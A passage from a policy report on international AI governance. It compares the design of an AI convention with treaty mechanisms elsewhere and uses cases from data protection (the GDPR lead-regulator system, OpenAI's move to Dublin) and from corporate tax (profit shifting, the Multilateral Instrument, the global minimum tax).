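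The comparison is also too favorable to the AI convention in another respect. When Britain allowed petitions, the burden fell on its government, which would sometimes lose cases, and no company could respond by moving to France. A government that extends the AI convention's chapters to companies has to consider whether developers will withhold products or invest elsewhere. That may reduce the number of early adopters and make the remaining governments more reluctant to follow.

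### A minimum menu

The European Social Charter is the Council of Europe's treaty on rights such as fair pay, housing and social security. Its drafters accepted that poorer states could not guarantee all of these at once, so they let each state choose, with a floor. Under the revised Charter of 1996 a state must accept at least six of nine core articles, which include the right to organise and the right to social security. It must also accept enough other provisions to reach 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs, out of 31 articles and 98 paragraphs. (The 1961 original asked for five of seven core articles, and ten articles or 45 paragraphs in all.)

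A state can add provisions at any time, but to remove any it must wait five years from the date the Charter began to bind it, give six months' notice, and stay above the minimum. The AI convention, by contrast, treats increases and reductions in a state's commitments alike.

A government can accept only the minimum, as Georgia did with 63 paragraphs, or all 98, as France did. It can also pick the paragraphs its existing law already satisfies, in which case ratification changes nothing at first. Still, other states can see which promises a government has made and which it has avoided, and the Charter's supervisors can ask about the paragraphs it left out. The tax treaty with optional clauses discussed in the section on corporate tax has a similar compulsory core.

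### A discount for strict declarations

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol protect lenders and leasing companies that finance aircraft. Several of the protections apply only in states that opt in by declaration. The most important is an insolvency rule called Alternative A. When an airline goes bankrupt, its administrator must, by the end of a fixed waiting period, either make good the airline's defaults and agree to perform the contract in future or hand back the aircraft.

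Governments have a financial reason to make these declarations. Export credit agencies are public bodies that back loans to foreign buyers of their country's goods, and they charge a premium for the risk. Under a 2011 understanding negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, they may cut the minimum premium on an aircraft by up to 10 per cent if the airline is based in a state that has made the "qualifying declarations". These are:

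- Alternative A, with a waiting period of no more than 60 days
- a right for creditors to have the aircraft deregistered and exported
- freedom for the parties to choose which law governs their contract
- at least one of two rules that give creditors quick remedies, either without going to court or through fast court orders.

The state must also avoid certain declarations that would undo these protections.

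Suppose an airline borrows $80 million for an aircraft with an agency's backing, and the minimum premium is 10 per cent of the loan, paid at the start. (The real premium varies with the airline's credit rating and changes over time.) The airline pays $8 million without the declarations, but with them the agency can cut the premium by a tenth, which saves the airline $800,000, or 1 per cent of the loan.

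That is a modest sum for a government, but it goes to a national airline, which then has a reason to lobby its transport ministry for the declarations. Private lenders may also charge less where they can recover an aircraft quickly, so it is hard to say how many states made the declarations because of the discount itself.

India's experience shows that rewarding states for declarations does little unless someone checks that courts and officials honour them. India joined the Cape Town Convention in 2008 and chose Alternative A, but parliament did not pass a full implementing law until 2025. When the airline Go First entered insolvency in May 2023, a tribunal froze its assets, including aircraft that belonged to leasing companies. The Delhi High Court did not order the aviation regulator to deregister 54 of those aircraft until April 2024.

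### What the AI convention lacks

The AI convention has none of the three features that seem to have moved states in these older treaties.

| Treaty | If a state makes no choice | Minimum | Reward for the stronger choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ optional clause | No compulsory jurisdiction | None | Right to sue other accepting states |
| European human rights convention before 1998 | Rights bind it, but no individual petitions | None on enforcement | None in the treaty |
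| Revised Social Charter | It cannot properly join | 6 core articles, and 16 articles or 63 paragraphs | None |
| Cape Town aircraft protocol | Alternative A does not apply | None for the optional protections | Up to 10 per cent off the export credit premium |
| AI convention | Not specified | "Appropriate" measures | None |

The AI convention imposes a duty and lets states choose how to fulfil it, but unusually, it sets no default for a state that makes no choice. Drafters can easily supply one, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows. Vermeer and Akande explain that parties to that convention must accept compulsory dispute settlement but may choose among several courts and tribunals. If a state chooses none, its disputes go to arbitration.

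The convention sets no minimum list of provisions that every state must apply to companies. It does require states to address risks from private actors, but this duty is so vague that a voluntary code might satisfy it. The convention could have followed the Social Charter's model. For example, it could have required every state to apply the provisions on risk management and remedies to companies, and to choose two more. Developers would then have known the minimum duties they would face in any member state.

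The treaty gives Norway no reward for choosing the chapters, and developers might respond by selling there later or not at all. Strict declarations were easier to encourage under the Cape Town Convention, because lenders and airlines both want them. With AI, the companies most directly affected would generally prefer weaker declarations, so any reward for strict ones would have to come from other governments.

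### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed a reward of that kind, backed by a penalty. A new international AI organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforce them. It would inspect each country's regulatory system, while national regulators would still license and supervise developers. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

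Trager and co-authors took the design from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States stops airlines from adding flights if their home regulator falls short of its standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of deficient countries, and banks become wary of doing business there. In both cases the prospect of losing business puts enough pressure on countries that nobody has to persuade them to sign a declaration.

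In the earlier test of when a move pays, certification would raise S, the profit lost on sales. A developer that moved its training to an uncertified country would lose its customers in all the certified ones, so a move that was once a cheap way to avoid a rule would cost it most of its business. Certification would also greatly reduce the pressure on small states like Norway, since a developer could not escape the minimum by ignoring one of them.

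There are good objections to this scheme, and the first is that the United States might not join. The threat of trade penalties is only as strong as the markets and chip suppliers behind it, and the United States has the leading developers and great influence over chips. It would accept no more than an optional clause in the AI convention, and it is hard to see why a government that resisted a declaration would agree to trade penalties. If it stayed out, the certified countries would have to abandon the scheme or ban American AI, which few could do without.

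Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import rule. They couldn't tell from an aircraft part which model helped an engineer design it, and a company can use a foreign model over the internet without anything crossing a border. The export rule looks far more workable because chips are physical objects with few manufacturers. But it would hurt countries that have no AI regulator simply because they are poor, and they would reasonably ask who wrote the standards. Trade law is another obstacle. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid discrimination between members, and the exceptions for public safety and national security have uncertain limits.

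The certifier could easily fail a small country, but failing China or the United States would cause a diplomatic crisis, so it would probably be lenient towards the states where most frontier training happens. Limiting inspection to civilian work would make this worse, because a government could exempt a laboratory by labelling its work as defence. A club of willing states that began with chips and a short list of standards would reduce these problems, but it would at first leave out the governments whose developers matter most.

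## Data protection: choosing Ireland as the lead regulator

A scheme of certified countries would depend on governments trusting each other's regulators. The EU has run a system of that kind for personal data since May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The same rules bind companies in every member state, so a company can't get weaker rules by moving from Paris to Dublin, but it can choose which regulator enforces them.

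### One authority for thirty countries

The GDPR applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A company with an establishment in the EEA must follow the GDPR in everything it does in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever its computers are. A company without one must follow it when it offers goods or services to people in the EEA or monitors their behaviour there. A foreign developer that offers a chatbot to people in the EEA therefore can't avoid the GDPR by having no establishment there.

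Each EU country has its own data protection authority. When a company handles the data of people in several countries, one authority takes the lead under an arrangement called the one-stop shop. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its "main establishment" or its only establishment in the EU. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. An American company that puts its European headquarters in Dublin therefore makes the Irish Data Protection Commission its lead regulator across the EU.

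A cross-border case runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone complains to their own national authority, which passes the complaint to the lead. The lead can also open a case itself.
2. The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.
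4. The lead issues the final decision, and the company can challenge it in that country's courts.

Other authorities can still handle a case that affects people only in their own country and take temporary measures in an emergency. But a French or Italian regulator that disagrees with the lead regulator on an ordinary cross-border case has to persuade the Board.

The European Data Protection Board has tried to stop companies from claiming a lead authority through a nominal EU office. In a February 2024 opinion, it said that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out. If executives in San Francisco make those decisions, the company has no main establishment in the EU and must answer to each national authority. It is less clear how this test applies to a company with only one EU office.

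### OpenAI moves to Dublin

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. It began investigating after a bug on 20 March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's chats, according to its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

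Italy's data protection authority suspended its order against ChatGPT on 11 April, subject to nine conditions. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had published a notice about its use of personal data in training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and started asking users their age. ChatGPT then returned to Italy.

OpenAI registered an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, on 24 March 2023 and opened a Dublin office that September. On 15 February 2024 it made the Irish company the provider of ChatGPT to users in the EEA and Switzerland, as OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates* explains. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) names the same company as the data controller for those users, the body legally responsible for deciding how to use their data. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment, also on 15 February.

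OpenAI's move to Dublin was only on paper, as its research and computers stayed where they were. Techzine's *OpenAI's new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* reported only five job openings in Dublin at the time and compared the move to earlier ones by Apple, Google, Meta, TikTok and X.

OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. It registered the Irish company six days before the Italian order, so the order can't have prompted the registration. Trade press such as ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* read the later change of controller as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. The best evidence for that reading may be that OpenAI left British users with its American company. Britain kept nearly the same data protection rules when it left the EU but is outside the one-stop shop, so moving those users to the Irish company would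 not have spared OpenAI from dealing with the British regulator separately. Swiss users don't fit this pattern, because OpenAI moved them to the Irish company even though Switzerland is also outside the one-stop shop. None of this is improper, because lawmakers created the one-stop shop partly to spare companies thirty separate investigations.

The effect on individual complaints was immediate. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one complaint from start to finish. In June 2023 a user asked OpenAI for a copy of any of their personal data that it had used in training. The user was dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority in October. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland in April 2024, and the Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI about it in late September.

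OpenAI then gave the user the data it held on them. It explained that its training data is not indexed by person, so it could search for an email address but not find every mention of someone. It promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training runs. The user was still unhappy, but did not reply when the Irish authority asked whether to take the matter further. In May 2025 the authority recorded the complaint as settled, nineteen months after the user made it.

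The privacy group noyb complained in Austria in 2024 that ChatGPT gave false information about people. That complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending nineteen months after filing.

### What became of the Italian fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, three weeks before Ireland recognised the establishment. It then sent the alleged offences that were still continuing to Dublin and kept those it considered finished. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the finished offences, which included failing to report the March 2023 breach and training models without first identifying a legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

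On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the entire decision. It ruled only on competence and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a non-binding 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the previous authority has already taken its final decision. The court held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have handed over the whole case in February 2024.

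The dispute was largely over one word in the Board's 2019 opinion, which said that the question arises "mainly" with continuing offences. The Garante took this to mean that finished offences stay with the authority already handling them. The court took it as a remark about how often the question arises. It added that the Garante's approach would require a judge to decide whether an offence was continuing, which is part of the merits, before knowing which authority could examine the merits. It also noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

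Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, reply that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it up. An authority leads because the company has an establishment in its country, and the conduct was over before OpenAI had one. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours from learning of the data breach to report it. If it learned of the breach on the day it occurred, the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, the day before it registered the Irish company. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), instead presumes that Ireland will deal with the alleged offences and writes that the file "merely changes hands".

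The law firm's reading fits the Board's opinion better, since there would be little point in transferring a case to an authority that could not continue it. But the Board was thinking mostly of continuing offences, and nobody has yet tested whether Ireland can punish finished ones. Christakis and Monga suggest asking the EU's Court of Justice. The Italian ruling comes from a single judge, who split the legal costs because the questions were new, and the Garante could appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal, but its timeline ends with the annulment.

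If the ruling stands, a paper move could save a company more than the earlier test counted. That test included only costs avoided after the move, but on the Rome court's reasoning, a company can also escape cases that are already open, as long as it moves before the final decision. The hypothetical paper move in the earlier table had to save more than $20 million to pay for itself, and avoiding one fine the size of the Italian one would cover most of that. A company could do even better by waiting to see which authorities pursued it and then choosing a different one.

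### DeepSeek without an EU office

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot was downloaded by millions of people within days in January 2025, had no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot from processing Italian users' data, after they told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them (Garante, 2026). According to Christakis and Monga, about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. They point out that if DeepSeek opened a recognised EU office a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other pending case.

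In the spring of 2023, OpenAI also had no recognised EU establishment, yet Italy's ban on it lasted about four weeks, while Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek's lack of an EU office explains why so many authorities could act against it, but the length of the Italian ban probably has more to do with the company's refusal to engage with the regulator.

DeepSeek may also have less to fear from a fine than OpenAI does, because a European authority would struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in Europe.

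### Is Ireland a soft regulator?

Critics have long accused Ireland of going easy on the technology companies based there. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Spain and Italy have all formally expressed concern about its enforcement. Noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on the day the GDPR took effect in 2018. Those complaints were still in dispute in January 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected Ireland's challenge to the European Data Protection Board's instruction to investigate them further. Noyb also condemned Ireland's appointment in 2025 of a data protection commissioner who had worked in public policy at Facebook and WhatsApp.

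Ireland's defenders can point to the size of its fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total since May 2018 at €4.04 billion, including €530 million imposed on TikTok in 2025 for transferring European users' data to China. The TikTok fine is about eighteen times the commission's annual budget of €29 million, and the commission does not keep the proceeds.

Companies have so far paid about €20 million of this, or half of one per cent, according to the Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The authority says this is because companies are appealing against most of the decisions in the Irish courts (RTÉ, 2026). That is a fair answer to the charge of leniency, since companies don't usually spend years fighting a regulator that favours them. But they also benefit from the delay. At 5 per cent a year, a company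 that keeps €530 million for five years earns about €146 million, less its legal fees and any interest it eventually owes.

Ireland did not propose all of the €4 billion in fines itself. In the WhatsApp case it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to reassess the amount, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States, but only because the Board had ordered a fine that Ireland had not proposed. The later totals are therefore good evidence that the one-stop shop can produce large penalties, but weaker evidence that Ireland would have chosen them.

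Ireland has sometimes been quicker with AI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with persuading Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' posts, and X agreed to stop for good. The Data Protection Commission opened another inquiry into X in February 2026, over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. (Data protection concerns have also led developers to delay AI products in Europe, which the section on the European Union takes up.)

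These were real gains for users, as was the Garante's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023, but none set a precedent. When the Forum wrote in March 2026, only the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Lead authorities outside Ireland also face setbacks in court over their fines. That month a court in Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European headquarters, annulled a €746 million fine on the company. It largely upheld the findings against Amazon but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

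Google, Facebook and Apple set up in Ireland years before the one-stop shop existed, and low corporate tax is the usual explanation. A convenient lead authority was an incidental benefit for them, not the reason they chose Ireland. OpenAI arrived when the system was already running and its effects were well known, so regulation more plausibly played a part in its choice.

### New deadlines for cross-border cases

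The EU responded to the complaints about delay with a separate procedural regulation, which it adopted in November 2025 and which applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and produce a draft decision, with an extension of up to 12 months in complex cases. For simple cases, the limit is 12 months. All authorities will use the same test for whether a complaint is admissible. The lead will have to send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements emerge before it writes a draft. Authorities will also be able to close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object.

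The 15-month limit would have done little for the user who complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI, because Ireland closed that complaint 13 months after receiving it. The Dutch authority had taken six months to pass it on. The deadlines should matter more for the large inquiries, which have often taken years. During the negotiations, PPC Land reported fears that the regulation would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

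Under the new rules, a company still chooses its lead authority by deciding where to put its main establishment. The EU has avoided this problem for the most capable AI models because the European Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wherever in the EU the developer has its office.

### Facebook takes 1.5 billion users out of its Irish contract

OpenAI moved its European users to an Irish company. In 2018, Facebook had moved most of its non-European users out of its own Irish company, which until then had held the contracts of everyone outside the United States and Canada. Those contracts became risky as the GDPR was about to apply, because it covers whatever an EU establishment does with personal data, regardless of whose data it is. A user in Kenya with an Irish contract could have argued that the GDPR protected them and complained to the Irish authority.

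In April 2018 Reuters reported, and Facebook confirmed, that only European users would keep their contract with Facebook's Irish company. Users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would contract with the American parent company. At the end of 2017 Facebook had 239 million users in the United States and Canada, 370 million in Europe and 1.52 billion elsewhere. The change therefore affected about 71 per cent of its users, which is consistent with the usual figure of 1.5 billion people. LinkedIn made a similar change for its non-European members that spring.

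Facebook said it would give everyone the same privacy protections whichever company they contracted with. That may have been true of the on-screen settings, but the users lost the means of enforcing those protections, since an American company's promise is not a right that an Irish regulator can uphold. Fewer people could bring a claim, but the maximum fine stayed the same because the GDPR caps the most serious fines at 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, including non-European sales. For Facebook, that came to about $1.6 billion on its 2017 revenue.

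This is a very clear case of regulatory arbitrage. Facebook made the change weeks before the GDPR applied, after years under the old contract, and didn't need to move any servers or employees. It left European users where they were. The same step would not have removed their protection, because the GDPR applies to companies that serve people in the EU as well as to companies established there.

### Where the data and the servers went

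Companies can change contracts easily, so a stronger test of the GDPR's effect is whether they moved data or machines. One relevant study covers how much computing firms do, and another covers where they do it.

Demirer and co-authors, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used seven years of records from a large global cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR. EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their computing by 15 per cent relative to the American firms, so their storage per unit of computing fell by about 13 per cent (0.74 / 0.85 = 0.87). Demirer and co-authors estimate that the GDPR acted like a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. The firms mostly responded by using less data, which is a way to comply without moving. However, one cloud provider's customers may not be typical, and few of them would have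 been training large AI models.

In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied how limits on sending personal data abroad affect where data centres are built. They used a language model to score the limits in 158 countries from 0 to 6, covering 2010 to 2024. A human reviewer checked twenty of the laws and agreed with the model every time. The EU scores 4, and 71 countries adopted rules at least that strict during the period. They compared the number of new data-centre sites in those countries, before and after the change, with the number in countries that had not yet adopted such rules or never did.

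| Countries | Extra sites a year after the law | Standard error | Average before the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 3.2 | +21% |
| Economy closer to consumers | 1.33 | 0.66 | 4.0 | +33% |
| Economy further from consumers | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.2 | +3% |
| Richer half | 1.05 | 0.58 | 4.8 | +22% |

The full-sample estimate is positive but could easily be zero, since two standard errors either side of it run from about 1.3 fewer sites a year to 2.6 more. The effect is clearest in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers and so handle more personal data. Even that result is only just statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is the only one of the seven main estimates that is. If the law had no effect anywhere and the seven tests were independent, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one such result. The tests overlap,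 so this figure is only a rough guide.

Some of the supporting checks are more persuasive. Data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which handle almost no personal data, did not respond to the laws. The countries that tightened their rules had not already been gaining data centres faster than other countries. When one country tightened its rules, its neighbours did not gain or lose sites, which is evidence against data centres moving next door to avoid the rules.

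If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what people usually fear, because a rule against sending data abroad gives companies a reason to build where their customers are. The same effect is unlikely for frontier AI training. Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that data centres rarely move far because they need to be close to their users, but a training run has no users. A developer can train a model on another continent and bring only the finished model to Europe.

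## Corporate tax: profits that move without the business

The GDPR gave companies a reason to rewrite contracts, but there is little sign that it made them move computers abroad. Corporate tax offers much larger rewards for similar changes on paper, and economists have spent years measuring the results. Governments have tried to fix this mainly with a treaty that has many optional clauses and a minimum tax designed to work even if some states refuse to join.

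### Licensing software from a subsidiary

Suppose that a software company has all its staff and customers in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. It makes $400 million a year and pays $100 million in tax. It then opens a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent rate, transfers ownership of the software to it, and pays it a royalty of $300 million a year to go on using the software. The royalty counts as a business expense at home. In millions of dollars:

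| | Profit at home (25% tax) | Profit in the subsidiary (5% tax) | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| After the transfer | 100 | 300 | 40 |

The company saves $60 million a year, and its programmers, computers and customers are all where they were.

Tax authorities are supposed to prevent this with the arm's length principle, under which related companies must charge each other what unrelated companies would. The subsidiary should have paid full price for the software, and the home country could have taxed the gain. But unique software has no market price, and the company can transfer it before anyone knows what it will earn. Companies also shift profits by mispricing ordinary goods and services, or by borrowing from their own subsidiaries in low-tax countries and deducting the interest.

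### How much profit moves

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated how much profit is shifted by comparing firms' profits with the wages they pay. By this measure, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones in most countries but far more profitable in tax havens. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms made about eight euros of profit for every euro they paid in wages, while local firms made about fifty cents. They assumed that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, and counted the excess as shifted. In Ireland, the excess was about 94 per cent of foreign firms' profits (7.5 / 8).

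Multinationals worldwide shifted $616 billion in profits in 2015, or 36 per cent of the profits they booked outside their home countries. American multinationals shifted twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

The latest update is on the Atlas of the Offshore World, a data project of the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. In it, Gidron, Wier and Zucman (*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*) estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion of profits in 2023, which was 34 per cent of foreign profits but only about 7 per cent of all corporate profits. They estimate that governments lost 7.6 per cent of their corporate tax revenue as a result. Ireland received the most shifted profits ($184 billion), followed by the Netherlands and Singapore, and the three together received nearly half of the total.

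Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in industry, capital and research spending did not explain the gap, though many foreign firms in Ireland make drugs, chips or software while local firms run shops and building sites. As a cross-check, they found that royalties, fees and interest payments from high-tax countries to havens exceeded normal levels by $649 billion in 2015, close to the $616 billion of excess profit.

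Other economists get much smaller figures for American companies. They argue that US statistics can count the same profit twice, once in the subsidiary that earned it and again in the holding company that owns it. Gidron and colleagues reply that the national accounts and foreign-affiliate statistics they use do not have this problem.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours lower taxes, also objects that the original study confuses legitimate tax competition between developed countries with evasion, like treating New Yorkers who move to Florida as if they were hiding money in the Cayman Islands. The objection is fair as applied to the word "haven", which in the study covers Belgium and the Netherlands. But it doesn't reduce the amount, and the Florida comparison is poor because those New Yorkers really do move.

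Company records also support the basic finding. Clifford, Miethe and Semelet used German administrative data and found that groups paid less tax after they added a subsidiary in a haven. The amount of revenue lost is much less certain. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory put it at almost 10 per cent of corporate tax receipts, according to Agence Europe, about two percentage points above the newer estimate.

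### Headquarters, investment and jobs

Studies of headquarters relocations may be better evidence of real moves. *Relocation of headquarters and international taxation* (Voget 2011) found that about 6 per cent of multinationals moved their headquarters to another country between 1997 and 2007. It compared 140 that moved with 1,943 that did not. Some home countries at the time charged extra tax when a company brought foreign profits home. Voget estimated that raising this charge by ten percentage points would increase the share of companies relocating by 2.2 percentage points, which is a rise of more than a third.

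However, Voget counted a headquarters as moved when a foreign company bought the parent. A German firm with a new French owner would count even if every German office stayed open. The study is therefore good evidence that tax influences which country a group's top company is based in, but weak evidence that managers or researchers move with it. *Cross-border relocations of headquarters in Europe* (Laamanen, Simula and Torstila, 2012) covers only 52 relocations from 1996 to 2006, about five a year, even though it includes regional headquarters.

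Voget also found that companies were more likely to leave after their home country introduced rules against parking profits in foreign subsidiaries. A government that stops companies from shifting profits on paper may therefore lead some to move their headquarters. In April 2008, while Britain was considering such rules, the drug company Shire announced it would move its headquarters from England to Dublin. About a dozen companies followed that year, according to Voget's 2009 working paper, and the government shelved the controversial parts of the reform.

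The United States had more success against inversions, in which a company places itself under a new foreign parent but keeps the same shareholders. A 2004 law taxes the new parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it. Companies then turned to mergers with sizeable foreign partners, and the Treasury tightened the rules again in April 2016. Two days later the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have given it an Irish address. Dropping a move as soon as a tax rule changes is unusually strong evidence that a company was moving for tax reasons.

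Surveys of the research tend to find that foreign investment falls by roughly 3 per cent for each extra percentage point of tax. But the investment statistics exaggerate how much real activity moves, because they count takeovers and money passing through holding companies as well as new factories. Wages are harder to fake, and in Ireland the ratio of profits to wages is sixteen times as high at foreign firms as at local ones. If jobs had moved there as readily as profits, the ratio at foreign firms would be ordinary.

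Low tax, together with an English-speaking workforce and access to the EU market, has nevertheless brought real jobs to Ireland over several decades. The foreign companies that Ireland's investment agency supports employ about 300,000 people there, in a workforce of under three million. So low tax can attract jobs, but far more slowly than it attracts profits.

### Ireland's 26 per cent growth

In July 2016 Ireland's statistics office announced that the economy had grown by 26 per cent in 2015. Employment grew by less than 3 per cent that year. Several multinationals had moved intellectual property into Irish companies, and some had moved their legal seat to Ireland. Economists attribute much of the jump to Apple, which reorganised its Irish subsidiaries that year, though the office named no companies.

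Gross domestic product (GDP) includes the output of every company resident in a country. An Irish company that owned a product's design could pay a factory in Asia to make the goods and then sell them elsewhere. The profit on those sales counted as Irish output, even if the goods never passed through Ireland. Ireland's statistics office later began publishing a modified measure of national income that removes much of this effect.

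National figures on AI could mislead in the same way. If a developer transferred its models to a company in a small country, that country's statistics might show a sudden surge in AI investment even though no new laboratory or data centre had been built there.

### The Multilateral Instrument

Countries have signed thousands of bilateral tax treaties, mainly to stop two governments from taxing the same income. Companies exploit them by routing payments through whichever country has the most generous treaty. Renegotiating every treaty would take decades, so governments wrote a single convention that modifies many of them at once. States began signing the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures*, usually called the Multilateral Instrument, in June 2017. It changes a treaty only if both countries have listed that treaty under the convention.

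The convention combines several kinds of choice.

- **The minimum standard.** Each party's treaties must declare that they are not meant to create opportunities for tax avoidance, must include protection against abuse, and must give companies a way to raise disputes with the authorities. The usual protection is a test that denies a treaty's benefits if obtaining them was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. A party can use other wording only if it still meets the standard.
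- **Opt-out articles.** Most other articles apply unless a state files a reservation, and the convention lists the reservations it permits. They work in both directions. If one country reserves against an article, the article does not apply for its treaty partner either.
- **Matching clauses.** A few provisions apply only if both states chose them. The main one is binding arbitration, which lets a company demand a decision from independent arbitrators when two tax authorities cannot agree.

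Matching makes an optional clause much weaker than the number of acceptances implies. According to the OECD's *Signatories and Parties to the Multilateral Convention* (2025), 107 states and territories had signed by December 2025 and 32 of them had chosen arbitration. That is 30 per cent of signatories, but the 32 can form only 496 pairs, out of 5,671 possible pairs among all 107. At most 9 per cent of pairs therefore have arbitration under the convention. France and Japan both chose it and India did not, so a French company in dispute with the Indian authorities cannot use it. (The true share of trade it covers is higher, because the 32 include many rich countries that do a lot of business with one another.)

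Reciprocity makes sense for tax treaties, which divide income between two governments. It would make much less sense for AI safety, because Norway's reasons for requiring a chatbot developer to test its product do not depend on what India requires.

The AI convention could also usefully have copied the Multilateral Instrument's rule that a party may withdraw or narrow a reservation but may not widen it later. Unless it leaves the Instrument, a government can therefore only strengthen its commitments under the articles covered by its reservations, whereas a party to the AI convention can apparently switch to the weaker route at any time.

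By May 2026, 91 states and territories had ratified the convention, according to the tax news service RegFollower (2026). The United States never signed, and its officials said American treaties already had strong protection against abuse. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands are also missing from the list, but they have few tax treaties for the convention to modify.

The convention has had little visible effect on where companies report profits. Gidron and colleagues found that profit shifting peaked just before 2018 and then declined slightly, with American companies accounting for the whole decline. The share of their foreign profits in havens fell from over 50 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2023, after Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. Over the same years, the share for companies from other countries rose from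 27 to 31 per cent, although most of their governments had joined the convention. Ireland ratified it in 2019 and chose arbitration, but was still the largest destination for shifted profits in 2023.

The convention was meant to stop companies abusing tax treaties, and none of this shows that it failed. The royalty in the worked example depends mainly on pricing and on the gap between tax rates, and the convention changed neither.

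### How one state collects what another leaves untaxed

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, which in practice means groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) describes it as a "common approach". No government has to adopt the tax, but every member has to accept that others will apply it. If a group pays less than 15 per cent somewhere, governments can charge the difference in this order:

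1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can.
3. If the parent's country does not either, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

In the earlier example, the subsidiary pays 5 per cent on $300 million, so the top-up is 10 per cent, or $30 million. The group's total tax rises from $40 million to $70 million, whichever government gets the money. (The real calculation exempts some profit in proportion to payroll and physical assets, but a subsidiary that only owns software has little of either.)

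A low-tax country that refuses to collect the top-up tax no longer attracts companies by refusing, and it loses the revenue to other countries. Countries such as Ireland have therefore introduced domestic top-up taxes. The AI convention has nothing comparable. If Ukraine relies on a voluntary code, no other government can require the missing tests on its behalf.

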